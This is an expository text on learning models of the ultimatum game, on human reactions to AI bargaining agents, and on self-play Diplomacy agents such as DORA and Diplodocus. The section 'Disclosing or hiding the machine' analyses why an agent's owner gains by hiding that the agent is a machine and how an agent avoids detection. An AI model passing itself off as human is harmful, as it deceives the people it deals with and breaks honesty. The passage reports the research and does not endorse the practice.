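### Populations that make mistakes

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, modeled a large population of proposers and another of responders who divide a sum of 40. Each proposer makes a fixed offer from 1 to 40, and each responder has a lowest acceptable offer in the same range. Write xᵢ for the share of proposers who offer i, πᵢ for what that offer currently earns on average, and π̄ for the average earnings of all proposers. The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, is

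change in xᵢ = xᵢ × (πᵢ − π̄)

Under the replicator equation, offers that earn more than average become more common, and the rest become rarer. This does not require reproduction, because some simple rules of trial-and-error learning lead to the same equation.

Gale and colleagues then added mistakes. At any time, a fraction δ of the proposers confuse the game with another one and learn a strategy that suits the wrong game:

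change in xᵢ = (1 − δ) × xᵢ × (πᵢ − π̄) + δ × (θᵢ − xᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the share of mistaken players who choose i, which is 1/40 for every offer in most of the calculations. Responders follow an equation of the same form with their own δ. The mistakes keep a few low offers in the population. Without mistakes, low offers could die out completely, and a policy of refusing them would then cost responders nothing.

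The populations started with every strategy equally common. Where they ended up depended on how often responders made mistakes compared with proposers:

| Responders' noise relative to proposers' | Usual offer in the long run, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 100 times lower | 1 |
| 10 times lower | 2 or 3 |
| Equal | 7 |
| At least 10 times higher | 9 |

When the usual offer is 9, hardly anyone rejects it. Many responders would accept less, but enough would refuse 8 that a proposer cannot gain by offering it. Learning gradually reduces the number of responders who would refuse, while mistakes keep creating new ones. Whether offers stay at 9 depends on which effect is stronger.

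Gale and colleagues expected responders to make more mistakes because people pay less attention when less is at stake. To model this, they set each group's noise to

δ = m × k / (k + D)

where D is the difference in expected payoff between the group's best and worst strategies, and m and k are constants. When everyone offers 9, a proposer has about 31 at stake and a responder only 9, so responders can be more than three times as noisy. The usual offer was 9 in all 16 combinations of m and k that they tried.

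### How noisy responders have to be

The condition on noise is easier to see in a smaller game. Suppose a high offer gives each player 2, and responders always accept it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If a share y of responders would accept the low offer, it earns the proposer 3y on average, so the high offer, which earns 2, is better for the proposer as long as y is below 2/3.

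Let x be the share of proposers who make the high offer. Learning raises y at the rate y(1 − y)(1 − x), which is close to zero when almost everyone offers high. Mistakes, meanwhile, pull y toward one half, because a mistaken responder is equally likely to accept or refuse. When noise is low, the two effects can balance near x = 1 only if

(responders' noise) / (proposers' noise) = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)]

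For y between 1/2 and 2/3, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. High offers can therefore last if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, but not if the ratio is lower. At a ratio of 10, for example, about 53% of responders would accept the low offer, so it earns proposers an average of 1.59, compared with 2 for the high offer. The absolute amount of noise hardly matters as long as it is small.

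The figure of 5.8 applies only to this small game. In the full game, offers of 7 survive even when both groups are equally noisy. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that a small game is more useful when researchers relate it explicitly to the full game, and it identifies a separate minigame embedded in the full game for each such outcome.

The kind of mistakes responders make also matters. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, the high offer would be better for the proposer only if fewer than 40% of responders accepted the low one. Mistakes that leave half of responders accepting the low offer would therefore not sustain the high one. Populations would end up at the low offer however often responders made mistakes, unless mistaken responders mostly refused it. In the full game, offers also fall if mistaken responders mostly accept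 small amounts. Surprisingly, having up to 95% of mistaken players insist on an equal split made almost no difference, because responders who demand half earn so little that their strategy cannot spread.

This dependence is the main weakness of the explanation. A responder who accepts everything can only err by becoming more demanding, so random mistakes have an upward bias. When mistakes change a strategy only slightly, the model has less of this bias and gives different results. Gale and colleagues' firmer conclusion is that learning need not lead to the minimum offer, and they did not want readers to remember their work for the 20% figure.

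### Roth and Erev's learning rule

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, modeled individual players and compared the results with experiments. Their rule needs no knowledge of the other player's payoffs or strategy:

1. Give each option k a positive number qₖ, its propensity.
2. Choose option k with probability qₖ divided by the sum of all propensities.
3. Add the payoff to the propensity of the option just used, and leave the others unchanged.

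In their simplified ultimatum game, the proposer demands between 1 and 9 out of 10, and the responder chooses the highest demand to accept, also between 1 and 9. Each player's propensities for the nine options initially add up to 10. If they are equal, each is about 1.11 and each option has a probability of about 11%.

Suppose the proposer demands 7 and the responder's limit is 8. The proposer earns 7, so the propensity to demand 7 rises to 8.11 out of a new total of 17, and its probability rises to 48%. The responder earns 3, so the propensity for a limit of 8 rises to 4.11 out of 13, a probability of 32%. If the responder's limit had been 6, both would have earned nothing and no propensity would have changed.

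Under this rule, proposers learn faster than responders when a high demand is accepted. If a responder accepts a demand of 9, the proposer's probability of repeating that demand rises from 11% to 53%, while the responder's probability of keeping a limit of 9 rises only to 19%, because the responder earns only 1. By the time responders have learned to accept such offers, proposers may have found that smaller demands succeed more often.

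Roth and Erev tried several versions of the rule. In one, options whose probability falls below 1% disappear. In another, players sometimes drift to neighboring options and gradually forget old payoffs. After 100,000 rounds, 100 simulations of each, starting from random propensities, gave these results:

| Most common demand, out of 10 | Rare options disappear | Drift and forgetting |
|---|---|---|
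| 5 or less | 36 | 0 |
| 6 | 23 | 0 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 |
| 8 | 17 | 80 |
| 9 | 5 | 12 |

With forgetting, proposers eventually take nearly everything, but the model's versions barely differ for roughly the first 10,000 rounds, far longer than any laboratory session. Roth and Erev therefore argue that researchers should pay more attention to learning models' predictions for this intermediate period than to their long-run predictions.

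Roth and Erev compared the learning rule with an experiment in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. People divided 1,000 tokens ten times, with a different partner each time. In the first round, the most common demand was 500 in all four countries. By the tenth, it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but 600 in Israel, and Japan had peaks at 550 and 600. When Roth and Erev started their simulations from each country's first-round behavior, the simulated demands diverged in much the same way. This is good evidence that learning contributes to the changes between rounds. The model can't explain first-round behavior, because it takes that from the data.

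The same rule also fits games in which people accept very unequal outcomes. In the market game with nine proposers and one responder, players who follow the rule quickly reach the extreme split, as people do. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that too, so a game called best shot is a better test. The first player chooses how much of a public good to provide, then the second player chooses, and only the larger amount counts. If the first player provides nothing, the second earns most by providing four units, which leaves the first with $3.70 and the second with $0.42.

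This was the most common outcome by the tenth round. An inequity-averse second player prefers it to both getting nothing only if 0.42 − 3.28α is positive, so α must be below about 0.13. With Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution, 70% of second players should have provided nothing. Learning explains the result better than inequity aversion does, although reciprocity can also explain it. If the first player had provided the four units, the outcome would have been just as unequal in the other direction, so the second player may not have considered the first player's choice especially unkind.

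Simulations based on Roth and Erev's learning rule in *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?* suggest that ultimatum players move further from the selfish prediction when they observe other people's actions and payoffs.

### Imitation and reputation

Evolutionary models often assume that people copy whoever earns more. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) explain in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* that this copying often drives both offers and demands toward zero. A responder who demands slightly less closes a few more deals, so others copy them, and proposers can then offer less.

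Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund showed in 2000 that a responder can gain by refusing a low offer if proposers sometimes learn which offers that responder has accepted before, because accepting a low offer then invites more of them. Reputation in effect turns a series of encounters with strangers into a repeated game. It gives responders no reason to refuse an offer when nobody will find out.

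In 2013, David Rand and colleagues modeled anonymous, one-time encounters in which people don't reliably copy the most successful strategy. They found that generous offers can evolve without reputations. Like Gale and colleagues' result, this one depends heavily on new strategies arising at random from the whole range of possible strategies, and it changes when new strategies stay close to old ones.

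A few partners with fixed behavior can also change what a population learns. Cimpeanu and Stewart simulated a population of 100 people who each had a tenth of their interactions with artificial agents. The agents were more likely to accept higher offers, and they tried to offer each person the least that person would accept. Sometimes everyone became fairer, and sometimes the agents had no effect. In a third outcome, people made fair offers to the agents but rejected each other's offers, because demanding more got them higher offers from the agents. That outcome disappeared when the agents were set to accept an equal split half the time.

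### What Q-learners need in order to split equally

The far-sighted Q-learners in the model by Zheng and colleagues reach equal splits differently, by bargaining repeatedly with the same partner. Each agent has one table of scores for proposing and another for responding. Each table has nine rows, one for each combination of previous offer and demand, and three columns, one for each option. The agents choose at random 1% of the time.

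The agents learn in two stages. Within about 60,000 rounds, they drop combinations that lead to rejection or give the proposer a poor deal, which leaves three: both choose the low option, both choose half, or the proposer offers half to a responder who would accept less. The third is unstable because the proposer can lower the offer and still have it accepted, so play then settles on one of the other two.

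Whether a responder gains by holding out for a fair split depends heavily on the discount factor γ. Consider a responder who gets 30% in every round but could get 50% after holding out for n rounds. Holding out yields more total discounted reward if γⁿ × 0.5 is greater than 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the responder gains even after four rounds without a deal, but with γ = 0.1, a single such round is too many. If the low option is 10% instead of 30%, a responder with γ = 0.9 gains by holding out for up to 15 rounds, but if it is 45%, holding out for a single round only breaks even. This matches the simulations, in which fair splits became less common as the low option approached half.

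Even far-sighted agents (γ = 0.9) kept moving between fair and unfair splits when their learning rate was 0.9, because each new round overwrote most of what they had learned. With a high learning rate and a low γ, responders accepted almost any offer and proposers chose nearly at random.

Equal splits do not depend on taking turns as proposer, since they also emerged when roles were fixed. When 50 agents were arranged in a ring or line and each played with two neighbors, they also chose the fair options more than 80% of the time. But these agents still met the same partners repeatedly and kept a separate table for each.

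In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues describe a second model, in which agents on a two-dimensional grid raise, lower or keep their current offers and demands. Valuing past experience and future rewards again favored fairness. They acknowledge that few experiments have directly tested whether people learn this way, and that other learning models can produce similar patterns.

### Comparing the models with human play

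First-round rejections are the most obvious problem for the learning explanation. Responders in many of the experiments played only once and without practice, so they can't have learned during the game to reject low offers. Yet more than half of the responders in Henrich and colleagues' second round of experiments would have refused an offer of 10%.

Gale and colleagues argue that people learn to reject low offers outside the laboratory. Everyday bargaining is rarely anonymous, and someone who refuses a bad deal may gain a reputation for toughness or find a better deal elsewhere. People then bring the habit into the laboratory, much as travelers leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again. On this view, anger is how it feels to act on such a habit, and people call an outcome fair because they are used to it. Gale and colleagues cite an experiment in which players were randomly steered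 toward different bargaining outcomes. Afterwards, what players called fair closely tracked what they had ended up claiming.

The reply is plausible, and it fits the differences between societies. But it can explain almost any first-round behavior by assuming a suitable habit. Gale and colleagues themselves make a very similar complaint about fairness, that a well-chosen notion of it can justify almost any outcome. Even if the reply is right, people still bring a norm to the game, so it is more an alternative to other accounts of where the norm came from than to the claim that norms guide behavior.

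In the mini-ultimatum games, rejections depend on what else the proposer could have offered, which needs a more specific explanation. Aleksanyan and colleagues suggest that responders reject an offer if they would regret losing it less than the proposer would regret not making the better one. In the simplest version, an offer of 2 out of 10 is worth refusing if the alternative was 5, because the responder gives up 2 while the proposer misses out on 5. If the alternative was 8, the proposer could have kept only 2, so refusing has no advantage. People do reject the offer of 2 more often when the alternative was 5.

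Rejecting an offer counts as rational punishment only if it changes later offers, so this explanation again requires either future interactions or a habit learned from earlier ones. Aleksanyan and colleagues propose a way to distinguish such punishment from a concern for fairness. A rich responder who rejects to punish should do so more often than a poor one because a small loss matters less to them, whereas someone who cares about fairness would probably ask for less if they were rich.

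Rejections often continue into the later rounds of experiments, although selfish responders should eventually learn to accept low offers. This is weaker evidence against learning than one might expect, because in Roth and Erev's model accepting 1 out of 10 adds only 1 to propensities that total 10 or more. Ten rounds may therefore be far too few for responders to learn this. Overall rejection rates can also mislead because offers change at the same time. A better test would be whether experienced responders become more willing to accept offers of the same size.

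Raising the stakes does not clearly distinguish between the explanations either. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the size of the sum doesn't affect whether a responder rejects a given share. In Gale and colleagues' model, multiplying all payoffs by 100 has almost the same effect as dividing both m and k by 100, and their calculations still give an offer of 9 out of 40 after such a change. Both models are therefore compatible with Oosterbeek and colleagues' finding that offers hardly depend on the size of the sum. If responders accepted nearly everything at very high stakes, that would be evidence against the simplest versions of both models.

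### Training partners that make the right mistakes

If these results carry over to trained agents, whether a reward-maximizing proposer learns to be generous depends on its partners' mistakes. It could learn to offer more even if no agent valued fairness, as long as responders kept refusing low offers, even by accident, often enough to make them unprofitable. If responders stopped exploring much sooner than the proposer, it would learn to offer the minimum.

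But avoiding the minimum offer does not eliminate the generalization gap. Gale and colleagues' usual offer is 22.5% of the sum. About 30% of people would accept that offer on the acceptance curve implied by Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution, so the proposer would earn about 0.23 of the sum. An offer of a third would earn 0.60, so the gap is 0.37. An agent that learned to split equally would earn 0.50, so its gap would be 0.10.

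As responders, the fair Q-learners would look like people who care about fairness if they kept refusing offers of 30% from strangers they would never meet again, but they would lose 30% of the sum with each refusal.

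## Whether people hold machines to the same norms

The acceptance curves above describe people responding to other people. The same responders may produce a different curve when the proposer is a machine. People who reject low offers because the proposer meant to shortchange them may excuse a machine, while those who reject them because another person gets more may care whether anybody collects the machine's share.

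### Offers from chance and from computers

In the random-offer experiment mentioned earlier, from Blount's *When social outcomes aren't fair* (1995), responders were willing to accept less when chance set the offer. Another participant still received the rest of the money, so only the source of the offer had changed. In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that responders rejected unfair offers from a computer less often than unfair offers from people.

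*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reviews later studies, most of which agree with Sanfey's. An exception is a 2013 experiment by Torta and colleagues, in which people rejected unfair offers from a computer more often than those from a person or a robot.

The usual explanation is intention-based reciprocity. A computer doesn't mean to be greedy, so responders have less reason to punish it. But in many of these experiments, no individual received the computer's winnings either. *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan*, for example, describes a design in which the winnings go back to the laboratory's general funds. A responder who doesn't count the computer as a person has nobody to earn less than. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, accepting 2 out of 10 is worth 2 to this responder instead of 2 − 6α, so inequity aversion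 also predicts fewer rejections.

The table compares the explanations for an offer of 2 out of 10, using Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution of α.

| Who chose the offer | Who gets the other 8 | Inequity aversion | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | That person | 70% reject | Many reject |
| Chance or a machine | A person | 70% reject | Few reject |
| A machine | Nobody | Nobody rejects | Few reject |

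The explanations predict clearly different results only when chance or a machine chooses the offer and a person gets the rest, as in Blount's experiment. Her responders were more willing than usual to accept unequal offers, but some still rejected them, so neither explanation is enough by itself. Sanfey's result shows that rejection rates can change when the proposer is a computer, but it is much weaker evidence of why.

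### Offers from AI systems

More recent experiments often find little or no difference in how people respond to human and artificial proposers. Treiman and colleagues recruited 217 people online to accept or reject 24 proposed splits of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another participant. A plain silhouette represented the human partner. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two, and a second experiment with 339 people gave the same result.

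Treiman and colleagues suspect that a silhouette provokes less anger than the face-to-face proposers in some earlier studies. The stakes were also tiny, because participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Refusing $3 therefore cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average.

Companies usually deploy bargaining agents to earn money for someone, so it matters more how people respond when a person benefits. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied this with 2,905 online participants. An early 2023 version of ChatGPT made some decisions on behalf of participants, who kept whatever it earned for them. The lowest offer responders said they would accept averaged 4.17 out of 10 from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a person. The difference is statistically significant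 but only half a percent of the sum, so a proposer could safely ignore it.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain live with a GPT-based agent over 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each delay cut the value of the first player's points to 60% and the second player's to 40%. In some sessions, the agent's earnings could increase another participant's pay.

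Responders accepted unfair offers from an agent without a beneficiary about as often as unfair offers from a person. They were significantly more willing to accept when the agent had a human beneficiary. Inequity aversion predicts the opposite, because accepting would leave the responder with less than the beneficiary. Responders may have been reluctant to take money from a person who hadn't made the offer, or may have cared about the total that people earned.

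Refusing an offer in this game is not always a punishment, because the responder may hope to do better with a counteroffer. But this is risky, because a responder who refuses 30 points in the first stage needs 75 in the next to break even.

Fu and colleagues also describe two experiments by other groups. In a one-shot ultimatum game by Ozkes and colleagues, people treated human and algorithmic opponents much alike overall, but gave up money more readily when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings. In a repeated game by Borthakur and colleagues, people rejected unfavorable offers more often when they came from an AI than from a person, and rejected favorable ones less often. That would make the acceptance curve steeper for an AI, so an agent that relied on the curve for human proposers would overestimate how many of its low offers people accept.

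*An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* states that people often reject offers below 40% only when they believe they are facing a person. The newer results contradict this. A designer who wants an agent to bargain with people would do better to start from the human rejection curve than to assume that people will accept anything from a machine.

### Taking advantage of cooperative machines

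People may expect fair treatment from a machine without feeling obliged to treat it fairly. Dvorak and colleagues had each participant play several games and found that most decisions became less generous or trusting when ChatGPT decided for the other player.

| Decision | Other player decides | ChatGPT decides for them |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Trust the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
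| Money returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |

The lower offers may reflect self-interest rather than less concern for fairness, because ChatGPT accepted lower offers than people did and a proposer who guessed this could earn more by offering less. People may also withhold trust because they don't know what the machine will do. Neither explanation applies to the returned money, because the person returning it already had it and would not meet the other player again. The drop from 2.55 to 2.35 is therefore better evidence that people feel less obligated to a machine, even when a person bears the loss.

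The drop can be much larger when nobody benefits from the machine's earnings. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from an earlier study in the United States. In its trust game, the first player can take a safe 30 points each or trust the second player. A trusted second player can choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role, and the experimenters described it as sensitive to outcomes much as people are.

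| Participants who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player in the trust game | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Second player in the trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The machine had already cooperated when the American second players chose, so they weren't protecting themselves from it. Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation, a greater willingness to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative person. Americans who exploited an AI reported little guilt, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.5 for those who exploited a person. In Japan, average guilt about exploiting an AI was 2.5. Guilt may restrain people in Japan, but participants rated their feelings after choosing, so the ratings can't show that guilt caused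 their choices.

Karpus and colleagues' data do not support their claim that exploitation is absent in Japan. Japanese second players cooperated less with the AI, by 10 percentage points, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed in Japan across the two games. There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

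These percentages can make the same policy profitable in one country and unprofitable in the other. Suppose an artificial first player learns from games between Americans that 75% of second players return trust. It expects 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 points from trusting, well above the safe 30. But Americans who know they are facing a machine return trust only 34% of the time, so trusting earns it 23.8. Its generalization gap is 6.2 points. In Japan, trusting earns the agent 39.2 points, so it is the right choice and the gap is zero. (The American figure rests on only about 75 people's choices, and the true rate could be close to the 43% at which trusting breaks even.)

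If people exploit machines because they think nobody gets hurt, they should treat a machine more fairly when a person benefits from its payoff. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its payoff determined another person's. But Fu and colleagues found that proposers offered less to an AI than to a person, and that adding a human beneficiary did not significantly raise their offers.

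Fu and colleagues think the first player's strong bargaining position may have hidden the effect. Selfish players would agree on an offer of only 16 points, because the second player could not gain more by rejecting it. In the last stage, the first player could claim all 100 points, which the two delays reduce to a value of 36. To prevent that, the second player would have to offer 60 in the second stage, also worth 36 to the first player, and would keep 40, worth 16. A first player who sees this advantage may use it regardless of who benefits from the agent's earnings.

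Some of the evidence on agents that represent people is positive. Treiman and colleagues cite a 2017 study by de Melo and colleagues in which participants treated computer agents acting for other people more fairly than they treated those people directly.

### Disclosing or hiding the machine

In some of Dvorak and colleagues' treatments, participants could secretly delegate their decisions to ChatGPT. The people they played with didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, but behaved much as they did toward a person. Participants generally expected others to delegate, so they hadn't overlooked the possibility. They seem to have given the other player the benefit of the doubt.

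A hidden agent can therefore expect to face roughly the human acceptance curve and human levels of trust. In the American trust game, trusting second players would earn it 52.5 points if they treated it as a person, while the best it can do after disclosure is to take the safe 30. An agent that discloses could also lose some of its partners. According to Fu and colleagues, Erlei and colleagues found in 2022 that many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when they had to pay for it.

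The owner of an agent thus has a reason to hide it. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment delegated 41% of decisions when they could do so secretly and 38% when the other player would know. Others did not treat ChatGPT better when participants could personalize it with seven questions about their own character, so making an agent resemble its owner may be a poor substitute for hiding it.

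An agent is easier to pass off as human when it doesn't explain its decisions. Another 647 people tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, and did significantly better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT always cooperated. They did better in most games when they could also read a written justification, because ChatGPT's justifications were more technical. Newer models may not be recognizable in this way.

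### When people know they are training an AI

Instead of relying on the human curve, a designer could collect responses to an agent's own offers. But telling people that their responses will train an AI can change how they respond. In Treiman and colleagues' first experiment, 110 participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, while a control group of 103 heard nothing about training. The training group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group.

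Participants may have rejected unfair offers as an investment. The later session paid 15% of the chosen round instead of 5%, so they could profit from giving up a little money now if the AI learned to offer more. The second experiment therefore included 107 people who knew that only others would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected more than the control group. Both groups also accepted fewer fair offers, apparently because they turned down more offers of $4. Knowing about the training thus made people less likely to accept offers of up to about 40% of the sum.

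Participants may have wanted to protect strangers from an unfair AI, or hoped that others would do the same for them. A simpler possibility is that some people rejected more offers because they felt observed, since the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the control group did not. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, cautions in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the team did not ask about motives, and that the setting may just have brought out people's usual tendency to reject unfair offers.

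People who reject more offers while training an AI can keep doing so after the training ends. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the same basic result. They invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before still rejected more offers. The researchers interpret this as a habit, because rejecting offers could no longer train the AI to make better ones.

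An agent that learns from such data will be too generous toward people who have never trained an AI. Suppose that 85% of these people would accept an offer of 3 out of 10 and 92% would accept 4, but that among participants who know they are training the agent, only 75% accept 3 while 92% still accept 4. The agent learns to offer 4. With people who have never trained an AI, it then earns an average of 5.52 per game instead of the 5.95 it could earn by offering 3, a generalization gap of 0.43. Participants who rejected low offers to make the AI fairer intended this result.

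## Self-play agents in negotiation and Diplomacy

The experiments above show how people treat machines. The most informative tests of how well a self-play agent copes with people come from Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. A self-play agent called DORA beat leading players in a two-player version, but did no better than average against people in the full seven-player game. People may have punished it for treating them badly, or their habits of cooperation may have differed from the ones it had learned.

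### Why the guarantee stops at two players

Self-play is safe in two-player zero-sum games because one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players are at an equilibrium and your opponent changes strategy, the change by definition cannot raise your opponent's payoff, so it cannot lower yours. It also does not matter which equilibrium you learned, because all equilibria in these games have the same value.

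Neither point holds when players need to coordinate. Suppose two allies, West and East, can take a province only if one of them moves in and the other supports the move. In one self-play run, the agents may learn that West moves, and in another that East does. Each pair takes the province every time. But if West and East come from different runs, either both move or both support, and they don't take the province. They fail because they learned different conventions, not because either is greedy or unfair.

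Seven-player Diplomacy is zero-sum because the players compete for shares of one victory, but two players can still gain together at a third's expense. Self-play is not guaranteed to work in such games, but it has produced superhuman agents in six-player poker. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this may be because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

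### How DORA learns

Diplomacy players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centers, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, everyone writes an order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. If the game ends in a draw, a common rule splits the score in proportion to the square of each player's number of centers, so three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers would score 66%, 23% and 11%. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and can only signal through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbor's unit.

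Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA for this version without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, far too many to check. DORA therefore relies on two neural networks. A proposal network suggests promising orders, and a value network estimates how much each player will eventually score from a given position. Each turn of a training game goes roughly as follows:

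1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 sets of orders for each player.
2. The value network estimates the scores that would follow from different combinations of these orders.
3. DORA searches for an equilibrium of this one-turn game. It simulates 256 rounds in which players favor the orders they most regret not having used so far, and then averages over the rounds.
4. DORA changes the orders of a few neighboring units at a time. If a new set of orders does clearly better against the equilibrium, DORA adds it and searches again.
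5. Every player draws orders from the equilibrium, or occasionally picks a candidate at random.
6. The proposal network learns to suggest the equilibrium's orders more often, and the value network updates its estimate.

The update for a position s is

V(s) ← (1 − η) × V(s) + η × [reward + γ × Σ σ(a) × V(sₐ)]

where σ(a) is the probability that the players jointly choose orders a at the equilibrium, and sₐ is the position that follows. It resembles the Q-learning formula, except that it uses the average value at the equilibrium instead of the maximum. None of these steps uses any information about people, so DORA in effect expects everyone else to play as it does.

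In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA faced five leading players, including the one ranked first on the website webDiplomacy. They could practice against it as much as they liked. DORA scored 87% in the 26 games that counted, or 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choices.

DORA still had serious weaknesses. The guarantee covers only an exact version of the algorithm that considers every possible order, which is impractical in Diplomacy. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent solely to beat DORA, it won 90.5% of its games, or 85.8% when DORA also looked for extra orders during play. The human experts did not find these weaknesses, or not often enough to win.

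### DORA among other agents

Seven equally successful Diplomacy players would each score 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues tested agents by placing one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, also searches for an equilibrium each turn, but its networks learned from human games. The "human-initialized" agent in the table learned first from human games, then through self-play.

| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's score (± one standard error) |
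|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4 |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0 |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% ± 0.7 |
| Human-initialized | SearchBot | 36.3% ± 2.4 |
| Human-initialized | DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7 |
| DORA | Human-initialized | 2.2% ± 0.4 |

A lone DORA scored 11.0% among SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot scored 1.1% among DORAs. Each agent did badly when the other kind outnumbered it, as one would expect if they had learned different conventions. If DORA were simply a slightly weaker player, the lone SearchBot should have scored more than an equal share of 14.3%.

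The two DORA runs are clearer evidence because they used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. If they had learned compatible ways of playing, at least one should have scored about 14.3% among copies of the other, but both scored well below that. DORA also scored less among six copies of its rerun than among six SearchBots, which had learned from people, although the DORAs are also tougher opponents. All these DORAs maximized only their own reward, so a self-play agent can fail in this way even when no player cares about fairness.

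Some of DORA's remaining shortfall may reflect orders it never discovered rather than conventions. An agent trained from scratch without the search for new orders scored only 3.5% among SearchBots, and brief extra training with that search raised its score to 8.0%.

Starting from human games helped a great deal, but further self-play undid some of the benefit. The human-initialized agent scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. The score fell even though Bakhtin and colleagues had limited the drift by letting only a fixed, human-trained network propose orders during training.

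### Searching close to human play

An agent can learn conventions from records of human play. The simplest method is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. But clones of expert players often play worse than the experts, particularly in games that require planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a compromise called piKL, in which each player i maximizes

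Uᵢ = (expected reward of πᵢ) − λ × KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy and τᵢ is the clone's. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two are apart:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log[π(a) / τ(a)]

It is zero if the policies are identical, and it grows quickly if π often chooses actions that people rarely take. If the other players' policies are fixed and action a has an expected reward of Q(a), the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

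τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

The larger λ is, the more the policy stays close to the clone rather than pursuing reward. As an invented example, suppose a neighbor has attacked you and you can strike back or make peace. Striking back has an expected score of 0.30 and making peace 0.40, but 90% of people strike back.

| λ | Predicted share who strike back |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.1% |

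The formula can therefore reproduce a human habit that lowers reward, but only if λ is large enough relative to the reward lost. It treats striking back as a habit that people give up when they would lose too much by it. The model has no variable for anger or for what the neighbor did to deserve retaliation, so it reflects these only as far as the clone has learned them from the data.

In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone did, and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six clones. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than a search without the penalty. DORA's most likely order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time. In chess, combining a clone with search improved predictions more for strong players than for weak ones, presumably because strong players plan further ahead.

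In a 2022 study, Bakhtin and colleagues combined piKL with self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. It models other players as having different values of λ, since some people stick to habit more than others. The clone stays fixed during training, which limits drift away from human play. When Diplodocus chooses its own orders, it uses a very small λ, usually 0.0001. It therefore uses human data mainly to predict what other players will do, and plays something close to a best response to that prediction.

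### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one, and they earned an hourly wage regardless of their results. For comparison, the tournament also included DORA and an approximate best response to cloned humans, which was trained on the assumption that everyone else plays exactly like the clone.

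| Agent (50 games each) | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among 43 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Best response to cloned humans | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

(The ranking adjusts for the strength of opponents and for starting positions, and includes only participants with at least five games. "High" and "Low" refer to the values of λ that the agents assumed during training.)

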